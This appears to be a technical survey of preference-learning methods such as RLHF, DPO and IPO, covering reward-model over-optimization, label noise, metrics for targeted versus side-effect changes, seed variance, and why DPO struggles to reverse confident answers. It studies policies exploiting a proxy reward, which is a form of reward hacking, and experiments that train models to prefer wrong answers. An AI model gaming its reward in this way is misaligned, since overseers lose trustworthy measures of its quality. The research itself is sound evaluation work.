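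Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, regardless of size. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Random error in the proxy can't fully explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. When answers are selected for high proxy scores, half of the gain in proxy score would then be noise, but the other half would be real improvement, so the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different form or the optimization exploits some other kind of error. Adding normal noise to a known score is therefore unlikely to reproduce over-optimization against a learned reward model.

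The results also complicate the use of reward-against-KL curves to compare methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but it reached a higher peak. The preferred method therefore depends on whether the experimenter ranks them by reward per nat or by the best score reached. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods, because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. Plotting whole curves is still useful because the comparison then doesn't depend on one unlucky value of β.

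In their runs, a KL penalty improved the gold score no more than early stopping would have. They warn that this finding may depend on PPO settings, which they mostly left at their defaults. All the models, including the gold model and its proxies, came from the GPT-3 family, which may have made the gold model easier to imitate than people are.

### Over-optimization without a reward model

DPO has no separate proxy score for the policy to inflate. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, nevertheless found a similar rise and fall. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three methods. Besides DPO, they tested IPO, which trains toward a fixed margin between the two answers, and SLiC, which stops widening the margin once it is large enough.

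Quality peaked at a moderate KL divergence and then declined. When β allowed the policy to move far, most runs did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model over-optimized almost at once, and IPO was the least affected of the three methods. A policy's accuracy at sorting preference pairs poorly predicted the quality of its summaries, and for DPO and SLiC the two were almost unrelated. Agreement with the training labels therefore can't replace testing what the policy writes.

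Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4's verdicts instead of a gold reward. When they fitted the 2022 reinforcement-learning curve to these win rates, its error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate much better than any particular formula. GPT-4's biases could also have affected the curve, since a request for concise summaries had changed whether it rated DPO or PPO higher a year earlier. Length probably doesn't fully explain the decline, which remained when the researchers added a length correction to the training objective.

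### How much preference data is enough?

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may spend, they predict that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The reasoning starts from a selection problem in which the gold scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons provide information on at most 2M answers, and the expected maximum of that many draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. The KL limit gives a separate bound proportional to √K. The lower of the two bounds limits the gain, so raising the other one, whether by collecting more comparisons or by loosening the KL limit, helps little. When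 the number of comparisons is the limit, going from 600 to 300,000 raises the bound by only about 40%.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model from the Llama family and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from the Qwen family. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons and had them select among as many as 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score and log M explained 99.0%, which is no real difference. The advantage of √log M was clearer for the larger proxies, and growth in proportion to M or √M fitted badly throughout.

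The part of the formula involving K fits the results less well. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers uses about 8 nats, so the formula, taken literally, implies that the gains should have stopped growing at around 3,000 comparisons, but they kept growing up to 300,000. The full theory can account for this because it multiplies M by the share of answers relevant to a given prompt, but that share is a free parameter. The researchers also selected and reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy against the proxies, which they list as future work.

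Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated noise, drawing each label from the Bradley-Terry model using the difference between the two gold scores. This changed 33.6% of the labels. The gains still grew at roughly the predicted rate, though the fit was slightly looser. Such random errors are most common when two answers have similar scores, and they tend to cancel out as the dataset grows.

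The amount of Bradley-Terry noise depends on the scale of the reward. If the answer key gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, every pair of a right and a wrong answer has a gap of 1, so 27% of the labels would be reversed. With rewards of 3 and 0, only about 5% would be. All these pairs would also be equally noisy, whereas people presumably make more mistakes on difficult questions. Removing the noise also affects training, because DPO can then always lower its loss by widening the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities.

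### When the labels favor a method

Like systematic errors, a mismatch between how the labels arise and how a method assumes they arise doesn't cancel out. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) studied two theories of how people compare short stretches of behavior. According to the *partial return* theory, people add up the rewards within each stretch and prefer the larger total. According to the *regret* theory, they prefer the stretch whose decisions were closer to the best available. The theories predict different preferences between a car speeding toward a wall it hasn't yet hit and a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. Under partial return, people prefer the first car because it has lost nothing so far, while under regret they prefer the second.

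Knox and colleagues generated 100 small decision problems in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery. They labeled the same pairs of three-move stretches according to each theory, then tried to recover the reward from each set of labels using a learner that assumed the same theory. The regret learner produced near-optimal policies more often at every dataset size, with and without noise in the labels.

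Each learner trained on labels that fitted its own assumptions. The experiment therefore shows how well each theory could work if people followed it perfectly, which is what Knox and colleagues asked. It can't show how the regret learner would do on partial-return labels. An experimenter could find out by training both learners on both sets of labels.

The team also collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people, rather than generating labels from either theory. Regret predicted these preferences better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. The regret learner also did better with small samples of these labels, though both learners were near-optimal with large samples. This is better evidence for regret as an account of human preferences, although it comes from a single delivery task.

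The two theories make identical predictions when both stretches start in the same state, run to the end, and involve no chance in between. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions, so the theories agree when annotators compare whole answers from a language model. Other assumptions still matter, such as how the labels are generated. Labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model exactly satisfy the assumption behind DPO's loss, which could put a method designed for another kind of error at a disadvantage.

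A biased oracle can change which method wins even when every method trains on the same kind of label. In *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) gave a small policy 12 fixed candidate answers to each prompt. An ideal oracle compared answers by a known true reward, with Bradley-Terry noise. The policy learned from a biased copy of this oracle, which favored the more redundant answer, but only when that answer had the lower true reward. In the main experiment, the bias could shift the probability of a label by up to 7.5 percentage points.

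The researchers compared SAIL, which trains on pairs sampled from the current policy, with their own robust version of it. This version adds a penalty for moving the relative odds of two answers away from those in the reference model. They measured the loss of both policies (lower is better) on a range of oracles, from the ideal one to the worst possible one for each policy within a set distance of the biased oracle.

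| Method | Loss, ideal oracle | Loss, worst oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAIL | 0.6923 | 0.6960 |
| Robust SAIL | 0.6931 | 0.6932 |
| SAIL with a tuned KL penalty | 0.6930 | 0.6933 |

Ordinary SAIL performed better under the ideal oracle. The robust version performed better once the test oracle had moved 23% of the way toward the worst case. This switch happened at 42% with a weaker bias of 5 points, and at 9% with a stronger bias of 10 points. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on how far the experimenter believes the oracle is from the truth.

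Robust SAIL's losses suggest it learned very little. A policy identical to the reference model gives every label a probability of one half, so its loss is ln 2, or 0.6931, under any oracle. Robust SAIL scored 0.6931 under the ideal oracle and 0.6932 under the worst, so an untrained policy would have done at least as well on this measure. When Li and colleagues required the policy's average true reward to stay within 0.001 of ordinary SAIL's, they had to cut the robust penalty to a fortieth of its strength. Including the untrained reference model in the comparison takes almost no extra work and would show whether a method is robust to a bad oracle or has simply not learned from its labels.

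## How can one tell that training changed only what it was meant to change?

After training, the experimenter asks the policy questions that the reference model answered correctly and counts the answers that are now wrong. The target change rate is the share of target questions that the policy now gets wrong, and training under an inverted preference is meant to raise it. The retained change rate is the same share for retained questions, and it should stay near zero. A *targeted-change metric* compares the two rates, most simply by subtracting the retained rate from the target rate.

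In an invented example, two methods train on the same task, with 500 target questions and 500 retained questions, all answered correctly beforehand.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Target answers turned wrong | 450 (90%) | 350 (70%) |
| Retained answers turned wrong | 200 (40%) | 10 (2%) |
| Difference between the rates | 50 points | 68 points |
| Ratio of the rates | 2.25 | 35 |

A reverses more of the target answers, but B has the larger difference because A also changes two-fifths of the answers it should leave alone.

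Subtracting the rates gives one point of retained damage the same weight as one point of target success. If retained damage gets half that weight, A scores 70 and B scores 69, but B leads once the weight exceeds about 0.53. The ratio favors B by a wide margin, but it would favor a method that reversed one target answer and no retained ones even more. A difference of zero could come from a policy that training never touched or from one that gets every question wrong. Experimenters should therefore publish both rates so that readers can apply their own weights.

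The two rates describe only one moment in training. Method A may have trained for longer, and when it had reversed 70% of the target answers, it might have spoiled fewer than ten retained ones. The experimenter can compare the methods at the same target rate by plotting the retained rate against the target rate over several checkpoints and values of β.

### Counting changes in both directions

Retained questions from an ordinary exam will include some that the model got wrong before training. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) sorts such questions into four groups.

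| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| Right before training | Retention | Forgetting |
| Wrong before training | Backward transfer | Non-acquisition |

Overall accuracy depends only on the balance between forgetting and backward transfer, so large changes in opposite directions can cancel. Changes can cancel like this even without training. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, tested twice on the same 18 flawed problems, rejected nine the first time and eight the second. The totals were close, but seven verdicts had changed, because the model no longer rejected four of the original nine and rejected three new ones.

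On multiple-choice tests, some forgetting is only lost luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model guesses evenly among the k options when it doesn't know the answer. If a is accuracy, the share of forgetting expected from chance is

(1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after).

The first factor estimates the share of questions answered correctly by luck before training, and the second is the error rate after training. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 70% to 60%, chance accounts for 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%, of answers changing from right to wrong. If 15% of answers changed that way, the corrected figure would be 11%.

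For questions that the model always answered correctly, a_before is 1 and the correction has no effect. The correction also makes little sense for target questions after inverted training, because the policy's wrong answers are no longer failed guesses. If the policy gets 10% of four-option questions right, the same reasoning implies that it guessed luckily on 30% of them, three times as many as it answered correctly. The correction is therefore best used only for retained questions of mixed difficulty.

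Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 trained models with their starting points and found mostly low to moderate forgetting. They point out that a lost answer may still be in the model, and that training may only have made the model less likely to produce it.

### What the other tests detect

The two change rates apply only to the questions asked, so an experimenter needs several sets of questions and some measures that don't depend on right and wrong answers.

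| Test | What it can detect |
|---|---|
| Held-out target questions | Memorized answers in place of a general rule |
| Reworded target questions | A change tied to the phrasing used in training |
| Held-out retained questions close to the target topic | Errors spreading to neighboring subjects |
| KL divergence on retained questions | Shifts in probability too small to change the answer |
| General ability tests | Damage to skills that neither set of questions covers |

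Rewording works best when the experimenter fixes the new wordings before seeing any results. Huang and Zhang (2026) did this in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, a study of how models respond when a user disputes their answer. They found that a model's rank when the user stated an opposing opinion was almost unrelated to its rank when the user merely challenged the answer. They repeated the test on 80 new items with a paraphrase of every challenge. Their measure of the separation between the two kinds of pressure fell from 0.86 to 0.65, so the finding held, but the original figure depended partly on the wording or the items.

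KL divergence can be a poor guide to whether a policy's answers have changed. If a policy's probability of the right answer falls from 99% to 60%, the divergence is 1.18 nats, yet the right answer remains the most probable. If the probability falls from 51% to 49%, the most probable answer changes, but the divergence is only 0.0008 nats. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reported that KL divergence and the share of changed answers correlated well across compressed models, and classed both as measures of distance from the original model rather than of ability. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines whether one conversion between the two holds for different kinds of change, and whether KL figures from different texts are comparable. Computing the divergence separately on target and retained questions avoids part of this difficulty. Training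 must move a lot of probability on the target questions, so the divergence there has to be large, and an average over both sets is a poor measure of side effects.

A general ability test is broader but can miss changes in behavior. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on mathematics and programming. They checked general ability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and measured 15 other aspects of behavior that training did not target, including truthfulness and refusal of harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning changed these measures by an average of 5.0 points, compared with 1.5 for reinforcement learning with GRPO. Fine-tuning raised scores in 28 cases and lowered them in 30, so the researchers averaged the absolute changes to keep increases and decreases from largely canceling out.

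The study also used equivalence tests to check whether behaviors had stayed the same. Failing to find a significant change doesn't establish this, because a small test may be unable to detect one. In an equivalence test, researchers set a margin in advance, here 5 points, and count a behavior as unchanged only if the data rule out a larger shift in either direction. By this standard, 47 of 60 combinations of model and measure were unchanged after reinforcement learning, three had shifted, and ten were inconclusive. After supervised fine-tuning, 32 were unchanged and 18 had shifted.

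Method B would pass a similar test on its retained questions, since ten errors in 500 put the one-sided 95% upper bound on its error rate at about 3.4%. With fewer than 59 retained questions, even zero errors couldn't rule out an error rate of 5%.

A method can also have a low rate of side effects because it barely changed the policy. When Elcock and colleagues added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning and raised its weight to 0.5, the average shift fell from 4.7 points to 2.3, but the penalty also removed some of the improvements. This is another reason to compare methods at equal target change.

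### What win rate leaves out

Many comparisons of preference-learning methods report a *win rate*, the probability that a judge prefers the policy's answer to a chosen opponent's answer. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that this is the only kind of evaluation that preference data justify without further assumptions.

Their argument rests on two requirements for a policy's score. First, when there is a single question, and the policy always gives one answer and its opponent always gives another, the score must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the policy's answer. Second, if a policy behaves like one model 30% of the time and like another 70% of the time, its score must be the 30/70 weighted average of the two models' scores. The same must hold for mixtures of questions and of opponents. Any policy, set of questions and opponent can be broken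 down into single-answer cases, so the overall score must be the average over those cases. That average is a win rate, except that the experimenter may first apply any increasing function to each preference probability.

The proof excludes accuracy at sorting a fixed set of pairs, because this measure gives full weight to answers the policy would almost never write. Zhang and Ranganath let the experimenter choose the questions and the opponent, and these choices determine whether side effects show up in the win rate.

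Under a deterministic inverted preference, the win rate reduces to a simple formula. Let p be the policy's rate of wrong answers and q the opponent's, with the two answering independently. The policy wins when it is wrong and the opponent is right, which has probability p(1 − q). If both are wrong or both are right, they tie, with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Counting a tie as half a win gives

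p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + (p − q)/2.

The reference model is never wrong on the target questions, so A's win rate against it is 95% and B's is 85%. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B. None of these figures reflects the 200 retained answers that A spoiled.

Adding the retained questions under the same rule raises A's win rate over B to 64.5%, because the rule counts wrong answers on those questions as successes. A is wrong on 65% of all 1,000 questions and B on 36%. On retained questions, the right answer should win. Scored that way, A's win rate on them is 31%, and its average over both sets is 45.5%, which puts B ahead.

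With this scoring and equal numbers of target and retained questions, a policy's win rate over the reference model is ½ plus a quarter of the difference between its two change rates. That gives 62.5% for A and 67% for B. The targeted difference is therefore consistent with Zhang and Ranganath's argument, provided that the judge's rule depends on the type of question. Choosing the mix of questions sets the weight on retained damage, and A would come out ahead if more than about 66% of the questions were target questions.

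### Answers that change without training

A policy's answers can change from one run to the next even without further training. Sampling is one cause, but answers also change when sampling is turned off. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, gave Llama-3.1 8B Instruct the same 25,282 test questions twice, using the same command, and about 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong. With different hardware or serving software, 2.4% to 2.8% did. They attribute these changes to rounding errors, which depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers.

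At those rates, 500 questions would produce between 6 and 14 changed answers, about as many as B's ten retained errors. Short answers that a model is sure of probably change less often, but the experimenter should check this by running the reference model twice.

The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Kübler and colleagues compared two versions of the same Llama model that used less precise arithmetic. One changed 8.7% of its scores with no loss of accuracy, and the other changed 9.0% and lost 0.8 points. They told the two apart with a one-sided McNemar's test, which uses only the b answers that went from right to wrong and the c answers that went from wrong to right. If there was no real decline, each change was equally likely to go either way, so the p-value is the chance of getting at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. It was about 0.00002 for the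 version that lost accuracy.

Screening the questions can bias this test. If the "before" answers are the same ones used for screening, they are all right and c must be zero. Even without further training, a model that errs 1% of the time would get about five of 500 questions wrong on the next attempt. All five changes would be in the same direction, giving a p-value of 0.03, so the test would falsely indicate damage. Using the fresh samples drawn after screening as the "before" answers avoids this.

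The share of changed answers, which researchers call the flip rate, has other limitations. In the pushback study, Huang and Zhang note that it counts correcting a mistake the same as abandoning a right answer. They also found that an opposing opinion moved answers about 40 points more on items where the model's own answers were nearly evenly split than on items where 21 samples had all agreed. If training has a similar effect, which their study didn't test, retained questions that have passed a strict screen will be among the hardest to disturb. B's 2% might then understate the damage to things the model knew less firmly, so the retained questions should include some that it usually but not always gets right.

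Another kind of flip rate counts the questions whose chosen answer changes when the experimenter reorders the options. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) shows that a policy can lower this rate by settling on the same wrong option every time, and recommends reporting accuracy next to it. For inverted tasks, reordering also exposes a policy that always answers "B". Such a policy is wrong on about three-quarters of four-option questions, which could be mistaken for a learned preference for falsehood. Rotating the options would change the content of every answer it gives, whereas a policy that had learned particular wrong answers would keep choosing them.

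### Harmless training as a control

Training on almost any data changes a model a little. To find out how much of the retained change comes from the inverted preference, the experimenter needs a comparison training run on data that should be harmless.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, included such a control in a study of whether fine-tuning data make models misbehave. They asked 200 multiple-choice questions about each type of misbehavior and sampled 20 answers to each question, before and after training. They compared the rates of bad answers using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the size of the change on each question and doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution. With 200 questions, a shift of half a percentage point could be statistically significant.

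They therefore added a second requirement. They fine-tuned each model on six harmless sets of questions and answers, on subjects such as astronomy and music theory, and measured how far it drifted. A shift counted only if it also exceeded

average harmless drift + K × standard deviation of that drift.

For each model, they chose the smallest K that kept the false-alarm rate at 5% or less on average. They measured that rate by setting the threshold on three of the harmless datasets and testing it on the other three, for all 20 ways of splitting them.

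In the invented example, six harmless runs might turn 4, 6, 5, 9, 7 and 5 of the 500 retained answers wrong, which gives an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.8. With K = 2, the threshold is 9.6, so B's 10 errors would count as damage by a narrow margin and A's 200 by a wide one. Six runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and another six could easily change the verdict on B.

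Chen and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning. In a comparison of methods, each method needs its own harmless runs, with the same β, learning rate and number of steps as its inverted runs, because one method may cause more drift than another on any data. The closest control uses the same questions and answers but always prefers the right answer. This pushes the model toward what it already does, so a harmless preference that requires some change, such as one for a slightly different format, may be a fairer match.

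### A measured case in Korean

Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, shows how much a control can change how a result is interpreted. Han used supervised fine-tuning on 519 rewritten answers to make an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, write shorter Korean answers with fewer lists. The share of replies with bullet points fell from 97% to under 1%, and the median length fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152.

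Han then measured social bias, which the training didn't target. KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias, includes questions about people that the passage gives too little information to answer, so the right response is "unknown". The original model picked an answer other than "unknown" on 18.6% of 8,139 such questions. Han trained three models on the rewritten answers, each with a different random seed, and three neutral models on the same prompts with the original long answers.

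| Training answers | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, rewritten | +1.34 | +0.46 | +0.65 | +0.82 points |
| Neutral, original | −1.39 | −1.60 | −1.60 | −1.53 points |

The new style raised the rate by 2.3 points compared with training on the same prompts without it. Comparing with the untrained model instead shows a rise of only 0.8 points, because training on those prompts without the new style lowered the rate by 1.5.

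All three style seeds differed significantly from the untrained model under McNemar's test. But the test treats the 8,139 questions as independent, and KoBBQ generates them from a few hundred templates, so questions from the same template share most of their wording. When Han resampled whole templates, the changes for the second and third seeds were compatible with zero. The gap between the two groups of models was still distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 3.6 points. An inverted task that presents each trivia fact in several conversational frames also produces groups of related prompts, so the experimenter should resample facts rather than individual prompts.

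Han couldn't establish which property of the rewritten answers was responsible. Models trained on original answers cut to the same length fell between the two groups. A fourth set of training answers, short but with their expressions of doubt intact, gave changes of −0.6, +1.7 and −2.5 points across three seeds, so a single seed could have shown either an increase or a decrease.

The style training also affected financial advice, where the model gave required risk warnings about 22 points less often. When Han instructed both models to write answers of the same length, the gap shrank to 3 to 5 points at 400 or more characters and was indistinguishable from zero at 200 or fewer. The model had apparently dropped the warnings mostly because it wrote less. This result is less certain than the first because the stored records aren't enough to confirm which model produced each set of financial answers.

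### Several training runs

A paired test shows whether two trained policies differ, but a claim about the methods that produced them also has to account for how much each method's results vary between runs. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about physical events, two KTO runs that differed only in their random seed scored 35.0% and 41.5% on the 200 questions that involved four events. Their overall scores were closer, at 47.8% and 50.3%. Two runs of another preference method, SimPO, both scored 57.2% overall. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing the seed of a 35-billion-parameter model made more difference than any change to the data or training recipe in the study.

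The training curve may not show that a run has gone wrong. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) describes two reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same early checkpoint of a small model and earned nearly identical rewards during training. On validation questions, the worse run scored only 10%, all of it for correct formatting.

Han's study also shows that three seeds per method can establish little on their own. A permutation test measures how often a random division of the runs into two groups would separate them at least as strongly as the real division did. Six runs can be divided into two labeled groups of three in 20 ways, and two of these are as extreme as complete separation, so the two-sided p-value can't go below 0.10. Four runs per method allow 70 divisions, which lowers the minimum to 0.03.

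Testing two methods with four seeds each, and matching every run with a harmless one, takes 16 training runs at a single setting. Repeating these at every value of β would take a lot of compute. An experimenter could instead use one seed to find settings at which the methods reverse about the same share of target answers, then run the other three seeds only at those settings.

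## Can fixed preference pairs reverse an answer the model is sure of?

Fixed pairs can reverse such an answer, but DPO's training loss may fall a long way before they do. Take a pair with preferred answer y_w and rejected answer y_l. Let h be the change since the start of training in the log-odds of y_w against y_l:

h = log(π(y_w | x)/π(y_l | x)) − log(π_ref(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)).

The DPO loss for the pair is

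−log σ(β × h),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so h is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693, whichever answer the model favors. The loss then falls whenever h grows. Nothing in it depends on which answer is now more probable.

Suppose the reference model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 and the chosen wrong answer 0.02. The right answer is 47.5 times as likely, and log 47.5 is 3.86, so h must reach 3.86 before the order reverses. At β = 0.1, the loss at that point has fallen only to 0.519, a quarter of the way from its starting value to zero. When h is half that size, the loss is 0.601 and the right answer is still about seven times as likely as the wrong one.

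*Reward accuracy* is the share of pairs for which h is above zero, so this pair would count as a success after the first useful training step. *Ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer the higher probability, so this pair would not count until h reached 3.86. An experimenter with an inverted task needs to measure ranking accuracy and also sample answers, in case a third answer has become more likely than both.

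### Labels that never vary

If the labels always prefer the same answer in a pair, the Bradley-Terry reward gap is infinite, and dividing it by β, the strength of the KL penalty, leaves it infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, concluded that the optimal policy then gives the rejected answer zero probability, however strong the penalty is. DPO therefore keeps widening the margin between the two answers throughout training. β affects how fast the margin widens, but the final result depends mostly on when the experimenter stops training.

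They were mainly worried about certainty that arises by accident. If people prefer an answer 80% of the time, five independent comparisons will all favor it 33% of the time, and DPO will then treat the preference as absolute. On a task with an answer key, the certainty is real, but it still removes the limit that β is supposed to set.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF suffers less from the same labels because its reward model never fits the infinite gap. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.386 is enough to reverse the example pair. A reward model reaches that gap once it gives the wrong answer a 60% chance of winning. How much further the policy moves depends on how long the reward model was trained. If the key directly assigns a reward of 1 to the wrong answer and 0 to the right one, the optimum from the opening section moves the log-odds by exactly 1/β.

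To restore the limit, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO). It replaces DPO's loss with

(h − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ is the strength of the KL penalty, the role that β plays in DPO. The squared error penalizes a margin that is too large as well as one that is too small. The target comes from using an answer's chance of beating a random answer in the data as its reward. If the data contain the two answers equally often, and an answer ties with itself, the preferred one wins three-quarters of the time and the rejected one a quarter. Dividing the difference of one half by τ gives 1/(2τ).

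The table shows how far each objective tries to move the log-odds. Reversing the example pair takes 3.86.

| Objective | β or τ = 0.1 | β or τ = 0.2 | β or τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, labels always the same | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Reward of 1 or 0 with a KL penalty | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| IPO | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |

If the two answers keep their combined 97% of the probability, a policy trained with IPO at τ = 0.1 ends up giving the wrong answer 73% of the time and the right one 24%. At τ = 0.2, a perfectly trained policy still gives the right answer 77% of the time.

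IPO also sets the same target for every pair, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out. If the right answer starts out 10,000 times as likely as the wrong one, reversing them takes a shift of 9.21, so τ = 0.1 would reverse the example pair but not this one. Papers also write the target on different scales. *Margin Adaptive DPO* multiplies h by β and gives the target as one half, while Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, gives it as 1. Putting DPO's β × h into Gaikwad's version would make the target shift 10 instead of 5 at β = 0.1.

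### Training on the wrong answer alone

Supervised fine-tuning on the wrong answer uses the loss −log π(y_w | x), with no reference model and no rejected answer. The loss starts at 3.91 for the example pair and falls only when the wrong answer becomes more probable. Once the loss drops below 0.693, the wrong answer has more than half the probability, so it is the model's most probable answer. No single DPO loss threshold guarantees this for every question.

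When the model is sure of a one-token answer, DPO gains little at first from being shown that right answer as something to avoid. The model computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. On the example pair, the first step of supervised fine-tuning raises the wrong answer's score by 0.98 units, lowers the right answer's by 0.95, and lowers all the others by a total of 0.03. DPO changes the scores in the proportions +1, −1 and 0. The two are similar because the right answer holds almost all the probability, so raising any other answer's probability mostly lowers the right answer's. The two methods diverge later, and they also take steps of different sizes, but a comparison on single-letter multiple-choice answers may find less difference between them than one on full sentences.

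### Why rankings rarely changed in 2024

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, proved the general version of the loss calculation above. If c is the reference model's log-odds in favor of the rejected answer, the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when its DPO loss is at most −log σ(βc). Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so c can be much larger for long answers. At β = 0.1 and c = 50, the loss has to fall to 0.007 before the policy ranks the pair correctly.

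They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using three seeds per model, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs when the validation loss reached its lowest point. The loss had fallen steadily until then, mostly because DPO widened the margin on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the model was overfitting.

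Models released by other developers also ranked answers poorly. Zephyr-7B-DPO put 54% of pairs in the right order after a correction for answer length. A policy that perfectly optimized the objective would have ordered about 98% correctly (the median over a range of β values).

These models are old and small, but the formula applies to any model trained with DPO. The 10% figure is less likely to carry over to an inverted trivia task. The pairs that Chen and colleagues found hardest had much longer answers and less clear labels than the easy ones. Trivia answers are short, and the key applies the same rule to validation and training questions, so the validation loss may fall for longer. An experimenter who stops training at the lowest validation loss should still check how many answers have reversed by then.

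Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone barely improved ranking accuracy either. This did not surprise Chen and colleagues, since such training includes no information about which answer is better. In chat data, the two answers are often similar, so training on one probably makes both more likely. By contrast, "Madrid" and "Paris" compete for the same place in a sentence. In *Knowingly Wrong*, supervised fine-tuning on wrong answers did change what the model said.

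In another experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the weight of the reference model's log-odds in the DPO loss from zero to twice its usual value. With a weight of zero, the loss is 0.693 when the policy finds the two answers equally likely, so a lower loss means the order has been reversed. But weakening the reference term also let the policy move further from its starting point. Ranking accuracy and win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose together while the policy stayed close to that point. Further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. A method that forces the reversal may damage the policy's writing, which is another reason to read some of its answers.

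### When both answers lose probability

DPO and IPO both depend on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that controlling this difference in IPO does not keep either answer's probability near its original value. Both probabilities can fall, as long as the rejected answer's falls faster. In *likelihood displacement*, the preferred answer's probability falls during preference training and other answers gain the lost probability.

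If the model stored a separate score for every answer, like a lookup table, DPO would raise one score and lower the other by the same amount, and the preferred answer would always gain probability. In the example, the two answers would tie at 45% each, and all other answers combined would grow from 3% to 10%. But a real network shares its parameters between answers, so changing two scores changes others too.

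In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) reduced the problem to one prompt and two single-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then trained it with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

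| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes, in other spellings |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

In the third row, only the spelling of the answer changes, so an experimenter who measured the probability of one exact token would report a collapse that no reader would notice. Razin and colleagues call such cases benign. They call cases like the other three rows catastrophic, because the probability goes to answers with a different or opposite meaning. Training with IPO gave similar results.

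To explain where the probability goes, they analyzed how the model scores tokens. Each token has a vector, and its score is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. DPO moves the state in the direction

(vector of preferred token) − (vector of rejected token),

and the tokens whose vectors point most strongly that way gain most. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so subtracting one vector from the other can cancel much of what they share. The remaining direction may have little to do with "No", and "Yes" can gain from it. Displacement is more severe when the two vectors are more alike, and when other likely tokens lie in the direction of the difference.

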